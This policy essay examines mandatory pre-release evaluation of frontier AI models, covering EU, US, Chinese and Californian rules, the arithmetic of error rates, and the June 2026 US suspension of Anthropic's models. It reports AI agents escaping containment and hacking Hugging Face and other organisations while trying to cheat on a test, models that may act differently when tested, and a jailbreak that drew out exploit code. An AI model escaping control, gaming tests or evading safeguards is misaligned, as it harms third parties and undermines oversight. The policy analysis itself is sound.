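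That trigger is harder to enforce than a release date because outsiders can't see when internal use becomes widespread. A regulator would have to rely on the company or its employees to report it, which is partly why METR also asked for much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Evaluators would also have to work with unfinished models, which is already possible. METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before publishing them. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. A later version might have justified a different answer, so early testing would have to supplement testing at release.

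### Duties that need no pass mark

Most of the weaknesses above count much more against a duty to pass than against the other three duties, which don't require anyone to turn an uncertain result into a verdict. If testers can't find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, that result doesn't settle whether the model should pass, but officials who protect hospitals would still want to know it.

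The AI Security Institute thought the science too young for certification but still valued independent testing as a check on companies' claims and a warning to governments. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. It published its conclusions, though it said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. A statute could require that kind of report from every large developer, including the token budget, the number of attempts and the version tested, so that readers could see how hard the evaluators had tried.

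This reply shows that immature tests don't rule out every mandate. But it doesn't justify requiring models to pass those tests, and a report of alarming results protects people only if someone has the power to act on it.

### Goals in the statute, methods in guidance

Legislators can also state what a test must achieve and leave the method to guidance that experts update. If a law passed in February 2026 had copied AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, by July it would have required a test that understated the time horizon of frontier models by a factor of seven. A law requiring developers to test "at a budget large enough that further spending no longer improves results" would have needed no amendment. AISI is now working towards a similar standard, which it calls "minimum informative budgets".

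Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the tests developers should run, so Anthropic can explain how it meets both in a single document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

Goal-based rules move power from the legislature to whoever writes the guidance, which is a serious drawback when the guidance is secret. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified benchmark and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued in October 2026 that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. It proposed that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money,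 and they already have secure facilities. The extra step would take time, which matters when the whole window is 30 days, but the centres could assess the benchmark without waiting for a particular model.

Companies can also argue about what vague goals require. Courts will find it much harder to decide whether a developer tried "hard enough" than whether it spent 50 million tokens. A workable compromise is to make the current guidance a safe harbour. Developers that follow it would be treated as having complied, and those that prefer another method would have to show that theirs is at least as good.

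### Would a mandate improve the tests?

Supporters of mandates expect tests to improve once companies need them. A little evidence supports this. According to its system card, Anthropic engages external evaluators as part of the framework it wrote to comply with the law. But no law required AISI's work on token budgets or OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, and METR examined Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. If legal duties improve the science, spending on outside tests should have grown faster after the EU's duties began in August 2025 than before. Developers could publish the figures to show whether it did.

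A mandate could also make tests worse. Companies that must pass a fixed test have a reason to train their models for it and to want it to stay easy. A duty to fund independent research on testing methods would avoid this problem and would not require a pass mark.

Supporters also point out that governments rely on imperfect tests all the time. Cars that pass crash tests still kill people, and drugs that pass clinical trials sometimes turn out to be harmful. This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but a weaker one to concerns about how large the errors are. Road deaths are common enough for regulators to learn which tests fail to predict them, whereas nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI. Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

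### How many errors are too many

Whether an imperfect test is good enough depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and the test wrongly clears 20% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones.

| | Stopped | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe models | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |

About 70% of the models the gate stops are safe, but the share of dangerous models among those that reach the market falls from 5% to about 1.2%. Both figures are accurate, so opponents of a gate can cite the first and supporters the second.

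The gate is worth having when 4 × *D* > 9.5 × *S*, or when *D* is more than about 2.4 times *S*, where *D* is the damage from releasing a dangerous model and *S* is the cost of stopping a safe one. If each wrongful stop costs $200 million in delay, the gate costs $1.9 billion. If each dangerous release would do $10 billion of damage, the gate prevents $40 billion of damage and is clearly worth having. If each would instead lead to $300 million of petty fraud, the gate prevents only $1.2 billion, and society would do better without it.

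The result depends far more on how rare dangerous models are than on how many of them the test misses. If evaluators missed half of the dangerous models, *D* would still have to be only 3.8 times *S*. But if only one of every 1,000 models is dangerous, the original test stops 0.8 dangerous models and 99.9 safe ones, and *D* has to be about 125 times *S*. This is a strong reason to limit any requirement to pass to the few models most likely to be dangerous.

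The comparison so far is with no testing at all, which overstates the gate's benefit. If developers would voluntarily hold back two of the five dangerous models, and the gate would also stop those two, it prevents only two further releases and *D* must be at least 4.75 times *S*. Official clearance might also lead customers to drop their own precautions, so that the one dangerous model that passes does more harm.

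Nobody knows the tests' error rates. When evaluators don't try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, they miss more dangerous models, while OpenAI's finding suggests that tests of behaviour may block too many safe ones. Because of that uncertainty, Hassabis would make passing compulsory only after the protocol has proved effective. But for the worst harms, calculations support requiring models to pass across a wide range of plausible error rates, so waiting for a precise figure could do more harm than acting on a rough one.

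A developer whose model failed would probably demand a second test. If that test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, blocking only the models that failed both would stop 3.2 dangerous models and fewer than one safe one. The retest would spare 8.55 safe models but also release 0.8 more dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only if *D* is less than about 11 times *S*. An easy right of appeal therefore makes sense for a model that might help with fraud, but very little sense for one that might help start a pandemic.

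## What the existing mandates have delivered

Mandates deserve the same scrutiny that critics apply to voluntary pledges, which is whether companies comply, but their record is short. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's evaluation duties only since 2 August 2026, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws don't yet bind any developer. China's assessment has the longest record, but that record mostly concerns forbidden content.

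### What the EU asks for

The AI Act covers evaluation in a single clause of Article 55, which requires providers to test their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Few standardised protocols exist, so the Act alone gives developers little idea which tests to run. Providers must also reduce risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

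The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55, and others must satisfy the Commission another way. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the code's section on severe risks, which requires signatories to assess four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories run lighter tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release.

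Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). These evaluators need adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip the independent assessment if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

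The first exception makes sense for small updates, but it is less reassuring because the earlier model may have passed only its own developer's assessment. The AI Office must have received a report on that model but need not have approved the report. Any model already on the market when the Commission published the code can also serve as the comparison. The second exception could excuse many developers while evaluators are scarce, and officials haven't settled who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a scoring system that the AI Office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. In October the office still described its views as subject to change.

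After release, signatories to the code must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. OpenAI signed the code, yet in June 2026 its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be consistent with the code, because the limit on delays appears in a measure on monitoring after release, and OpenAI could argue that it doesn't protect evaluators who test a model before release.

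The developer decides whether to release a model. It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin, and promises not to proceed if the model falls outside them. It must prepare a report for the AI Office before release but doesn't need the office's approval. The public may see very little of this, since signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires large developers to publish a summary with each new frontier model, so the public learns more under its rules, although the AI Office may learn more than any Californian official.

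### The Commission's new powers

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, and Meta is the most prominent developer that refused to sign, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Article 55 still applies to Meta, and the Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission can also interview staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the code's drafters had requested a year earlier.

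The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a regulation that came into force on 10 August, lets the Commission ask a company for a model's source code, its weights, the machines that host it, and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal how evaluators tested the model, which should make it harder to train the next model for the same tests. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR unusually generous access, but the Commission can demand access from any provider the Act covers.

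Under the regulation, the Commission must also consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with any relevant provider in at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest, but it could cause problems in such a small field, because the evaluators who know frontier models best have usually learned about them through agreements with the companies.

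Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the market. Article 93 covers restriction, withdrawal and recall. The August regulation goes further and lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, a preliminary finding of infringement is enough for it to order a provider not to put a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models and can do no more than fine providers. That claim is hard to reconcile with Article 93. He is more convincing on the practical point that even a valid order might achieve little if people could still get the model on the internet.

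The Commission first used its powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about their security, the access they gave external evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. MLex reported that more than 30 companies received requests. Euractiv's account suggests that this larger group had to answer questions about copyright, so probably far fewer had to explain their testing.

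### The agents that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI identified the models as its own. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and stole no customer data, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

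Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin relays Euronews' findings in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission's panel of independent scientists also held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

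The next step may be a formal investigation, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had asked, among other things, whether the attacks hit any organisations based in the EU.

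The voluntary documents and the formal requests allow a small comparison between voluntary and mandatory regimes. The companies cooperated before they had to, which supports the case for voluntary testing. But they didn't hand over enough, and without legal powers the AI Office could only have asked again. Both companies then replied to the formal requests. It is still unknown whether their replies contain anything they would otherwise have withheld, which would show how much the legal power added.

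### Does the Act cover testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before launch. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. On his reading, the most demanding tests of a model's abilities happen at the stage the law exempts.

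There are several replies to this:

- One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out, so its provider had duties to secure it and report serious incidents.
- The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.
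- Article 55 requires providers to address risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.
- The Commission told MLex that internal use might itself count as putting a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

The argument about GPT-5.6 Sol seems the strongest because it doesn't require a new interpretation of the law, but it doesn't settle anything for the unreleased model. The real-world argument has a flaw because nobody at OpenAI chose to run a test on Hugging Face's servers. Relying on the word "development" is somewhat circular, since a model used only for research before launch may not meet the definition that triggers Article 55. The Commission's suggestion would close the gap most completely, but if ordinary internal testing counted as a sale, the exemption would protect very little. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European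 Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case decisions were "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the law would need an update if the exemption proved to be that broad.

Both break-ins also happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine the companies. The Next Web notes that the duties had existed for a year by then, so the companies can't say that no rule applied, but they could dispute whether the Commission may fine them for earlier conduct. Another incident, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, came to light around the beginning of September.

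If the companies are right about the exemption, the broadest evaluation mandate in force doesn't cover the period before release, when its most serious known test cases occurred. The AI Office would learn of incidents in that period only if a developer or a victim chose to report them.

Australia's planned law would avoid much of this dispute because its security duties would apply during development as well as deployment. It would also make outside testing compulsory in a country that currently relies on agreements. But the government has not yet introduced a bill in Parliament, and the bill could still include a research exemption.

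### The American states

SB 53 holds large developers to their own safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but lets them choose the tests. Zhang and colleagues note that the law gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The EU's code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

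*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, explains SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma. If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence now so that later laws can be better. Companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks what they say.

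The study is mainly a guide for the officials implementing the law. It discusses basic choices, such as which companies to cover, how much detail a framework needs, and how to sort incoming reports so that officials notice the serious ones. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build up its evaluation ecosystem and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law had been in force for ten months when they called it "a critical first step", which is praise for its design more than evidence of its results.

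New York and Illinois have no results to report. According to Zhang and colleagues, New York's law requires developers to explain in detail how they will test for catastrophic capabilities and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will be more informative from 2028, when its annual audits start. If auditors there find breaches that Californian officials missed at the same companies, that would be good evidence that publishing a framework isn't enough.

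### China's assessment before release

China's 2023 measures require developers to pass a security assessment before a public launch. To pass, they have to show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

A Chinese national standard issued in April 2025 turned these aims into specific tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, it covers 31 categories of risk, mostly concerning content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, personal rights and unreliable service. It sets numerical pass marks for general-purpose models, a step many Western officials consider premature. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it spells out an assessment that the law requires.

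These thresholds don't measure the dangers that dominate the debate elsewhere. A separate government framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is voluntary. Chinese testers can evaluate models for such dangers. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often non-professionals could get a model to produce complete attack code. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators also require evaluations of catastrophic risk.

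Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models, which weakens the claim that requiring models to pass an evaluation before release will always cripple an AI industry. China's experience provides much less evidence about whether such a requirement can catch dangerous capabilities. Checking whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer is easier than finding out whether it can help someone build a weapon, and a developer can usually train the chatbot not to give the answer without delaying the launch for long.

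### Have developers changed what they test or publish?

The mandates have changed companies' paperwork, as Anthropic's compliance framework shows. Signatories have committed to sending the AI Office their unredacted frameworks and a report on each model. Previously, no office in Brussels could expect to receive either.

Companies haven't always obeyed the law promptly. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Euractiv found that many had supplied only sketchy information or none. That duty concerns copyright more than safety, but it is a fair test of what the Act achieves without enforcement. While the Commission had no power to enforce the Act, some developers fell short of its requirements, much as others had fallen short of the promise they made in Seoul.

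OpenAI's reporting of its two break-ins is more encouraging. Euractiv reported that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. Australia, which had no such reporting requirement, heard nothing until September about the June break-in at its health statistics portal. The requirement may explain the difference, but the Hugging Face attack was also far harder to keep quiet because the victim had already announced it.

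There is little evidence on whether the mandates changed the tests themselves. Developers were already doing more testing of hacking and biological skills before the EU's duties began, and AISI and CAISI were expanding their voluntary work at the same time. Few results on catastrophic risk have been published in China, which may be because companies concentrate on what a law specifies. Researchers could isolate the law's effect in Europe by comparing the tests that each signatory of the code reported in the year before August 2025 with those in the year after, and doing the same for Meta, which didn't sign it. If outside evaluation grew about equally at all of them, the code probably wasn't the cause.

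### Have companies kept their models away?

Experience in the EU so far offers little support for the British government's fear that Britain would lose access to frontier models if it passed a testing law. The major developers that Christoph lists signed the code instead of leaving, and GPT-5.6 Sol was available to Europeans nearly a year after the duties began. California has even more leverage over developers because many of them have their headquarters there.

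The best-known cases of AI products being delayed or withheld in Europe had causes other than mandatory evaluation. In 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, mainly because of a data protection dispute. Both decisions predate the evaluation duties. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, it left out Britain as well as the EU, although Britain had no AI statute.

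These cases show that companies will hold a product back from a market as large as the EU when they dislike its rules. A testing mandate could have the same effect, especially one backed by large fines. The Commission has only had the power to impose such fines since August and hasn't used it, so developers may not yet have faced the full cost of staying in the EU market. Short delays would also be easy to miss. Recording when each major model became available in the United States, Britain and the EU would show whether the EU's lag grew after August 2025 or again after August 2026.

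### Do the authorities have the staff and money?

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit has a technical background. Forkast describes a drive to hire 40 more people, including lawyers and paralegals, and puts the new total at about 165. The figures don't quite add up, but either way the office has fewer staff than the code's drafters wanted in July 2025, when they called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

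As a rough guide to the work involved, METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to examine one question. The code's drafters assumed that the rules would cover between 5 and 15 developers. If the AI Office made one study of that depth each year for each of the four main risks at ten developers, it would need 40 × 27 = 1,080 person-weeks. The safety unit's forty people, working 44 weeks a year, have 1,760 person-weeks, so the studies would take about 60% of their time. If every developer released two major models a year and each model needed new studies, the unit couldn't complete them even if it did nothing else.

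Most checks needn't be that thorough, and the Commission can appoint outside experts. The number of developers could also rise. The drafters warned that hundreds of models may soon exceed the Act's computing threshold, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to focus on the most capable models.

Hiring good people may be harder than creating posts for them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes a researcher who says that few Europeans have the right skills, and that those who do often move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities with more AI work than Brussels. Britain's AISI, which reportedly has about £80 million a year, has no regulation to enforce, but the code's drafters presented it as the model because it pays technical staff well above normal government rates, recruits quickly, and sends people to California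 to find candidates.

AISI's budget therefore shows that a government can buy expertise without a mandate, while the AI Office has had trouble getting it despite having one. The AI Office could still succeed. Its unit is about as large as some respected evaluators would need for a serious programme, and the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first public test of what it can do. The Commission's earlier enforcement of its law on online platforms suggests that the inquiry may take a while. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases within months of gaining those powers, but none of the early ones produced a fine in the first year.

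California needs fewer testers because SB 53 doesn't require the state to evaluate models, but the state still needs people who can tell a serious incident report from a trivial one, and they are in short supply there too. One person who worked on the Carnegie study has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Another has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is now at OpenAI.

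## Can governments be trusted with the power to stop a release?

The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model but has so far only asked companies questions. The United States has no federal testing mandate, yet in June 2026 its government forced two frontier models off the market for more than two weeks. Most of the evidence on how a government might use the power to stop releases comes from events in Washington that summer.

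### From a voluntary review to an export ban

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead (O'Brien, Associated Press). The order offers developers a voluntary review of up to 30 days and disclaims any licensing requirement. But under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government (Federal Register), so a developer couldn't use it to sue if the government required a licence anyway. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised the order on 8 June for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

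The next day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

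The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

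Anthropic's later tests support its own account. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic had a lot to gain from this finding, and the government never published evidence of its own.

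### The return of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6

Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks suspicious requests and replies. It stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding work. On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Public access resumed on 1 July.

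Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an odd word for an administration that had disclaimed any permitting requirement four weeks earlier. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Some of this built on earlier cooperation, but officials had obtained from Anthropic much of what a legal duty to give access would have required of every company.

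While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company "shared" their participation with the government. If officials just received a list, OpenAI still chose its own customers.

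OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer networks. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

### A framework only participants can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only participating companies would see the details. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites Politico's report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already read a draft and sent joint comments. The companies asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed.

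Secrecy is reasonable for the hacking benchmark. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order does not classify the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality and intellectual property protection. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

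The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal, and three of its details are revealing:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under an exemption that applies only to classified information. But Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says the government had acknowledged that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it in the meantime.
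- Most of the records, 28 of them, are messages telling AI developers which partners could have a covered model before release. The first dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing customers five weeks before they had finished the rules for doing so.
- Asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to a draft executive order dated 24 May, more than two months older than the framework itself.

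By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question is particularly important to Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it a private letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented.

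Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce relied on. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other is a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The regulation is a poor fit for this use. It concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia, but Commerce used it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including nurses in Norway. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

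More basically, using a model may not be an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if the controls already covered it.

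In Commerce's favor, foreign developers can question a model many times and train their own on the answers, a technique called distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained about. Giving them access might therefore amount to giving away some of the technology. The counterargument in the Harvard essay is that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

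Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answers might qualify as "technology" if they helped someone build a hacking tool, because the regulations define the term to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. He called the government's authority "plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. But the theory is harder to apply because Commerce restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous category of answers.

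The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable 5 and its answers are protected informational material. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never fully test that argument.

### The case against any power to block

Opponents of mandates see the June action as a preview of what a licensing agency would do. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that all software has vulnerabilities and that finding one is not a national security crisis. It asks whether officials now have a "kill-switch" for American AI companies whenever someone reports a flaw. R Street analyst Adam Thierer, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, blamed Anthropic for inviting such controls but still called the action a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

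The suspicion of favouritism follows an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government. In February the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), and the two sides were still in court in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills.

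Other facts make a grudge seem less likely. The warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. The government also restrained OpenAI, and it let Anthropic's models return within three weeks. Officials alarmed about hacking, with no procedure to follow, might have acted much as officials with a grudge would. There is fairly good evidence of unequal treatment, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic found it could do the same things, but much weaker evidence that a grudge was the reason.

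Opponents can make their case without proving a motive, however. If a company can't tell whether it lost a product because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, its competitors can't tell either, so they have a reason to keep officials happy on matters unrelated to safety.

This gives less support to the conclusion that Congress should not pass a mandate. The government withdrew the models without a mandate, and rejecting a testing law would leave the export powers unchanged. Someone who fears arbitrary blocking should also want Congress to narrow those powers.

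### The case for a statute

Supporters of mandates blame the lack of a law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight, but called what the administration had built "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Officials acted on a jailbreak report, without formal tests or an agreed threshold, after customers had started to depend on the model. While complying, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism two days before the letter arrived.

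No one publicly told Anthropic what would end the ban, either. An official told Axios, in a remark that Transformer quotes, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, a condition that fixing the jailbreak would not have met. But the controls ended about two weeks after the remark, after a fix to the jailbreak.

Supporters still have to explain why officials who stretched export law would respect a new statute. One reason is that a company can enforce a statute in court, which section 5(c) rules out for the executive order. But a new law would not help much if officials could still send an export letter whenever the proper procedure seemed too slow. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore asks for disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override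 "regardless of the authority used". Covering every authority matters more than most of the detailed safeguards, because otherwise officials could repeat the June action even under a well-designed mandate.

### When refusing has a price

The Center for American Progress also holds a third view, that the distinction between voluntary and mandatory testing has partly broken down. It calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only. Allen (2026) similarly argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them.

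The framework is still formally voluntary. But suppose that taking part costs a developer $300 million in delayed sales, while a forced withdrawal would cost it $1 billion. Refusing makes financial sense only if the developer thinks it would raise the risk of a forced withdrawal by less than 30 percentage points. After June, a cautious board might well expect a larger increase.

In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the newsletter writer hightechir argues that the order's design pressures developers to take part. The government helps select the partners who get early access, so taking part can bring a commercial advantage. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. But hightechir acknowledges that the framework could become irrelevant if nothing forces companies to join.

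The events of June support this reading less well than its advocates suggest. By its own account, Anthropic had worked with the US government and Britain's AISI for weeks before the launch to attack Fable 5's safeguards. It got into trouble for refusing to withdraw the model, not for refusing tests. The episode therefore shows that rejecting a request to hold back a model can have serious consequences, but it is weaker evidence of what happens to a developer that declines to be tested. If a leading developer skipped the review, released a covered model and faced no consequences, the claim that licensing already exists in practice would look exaggerated.

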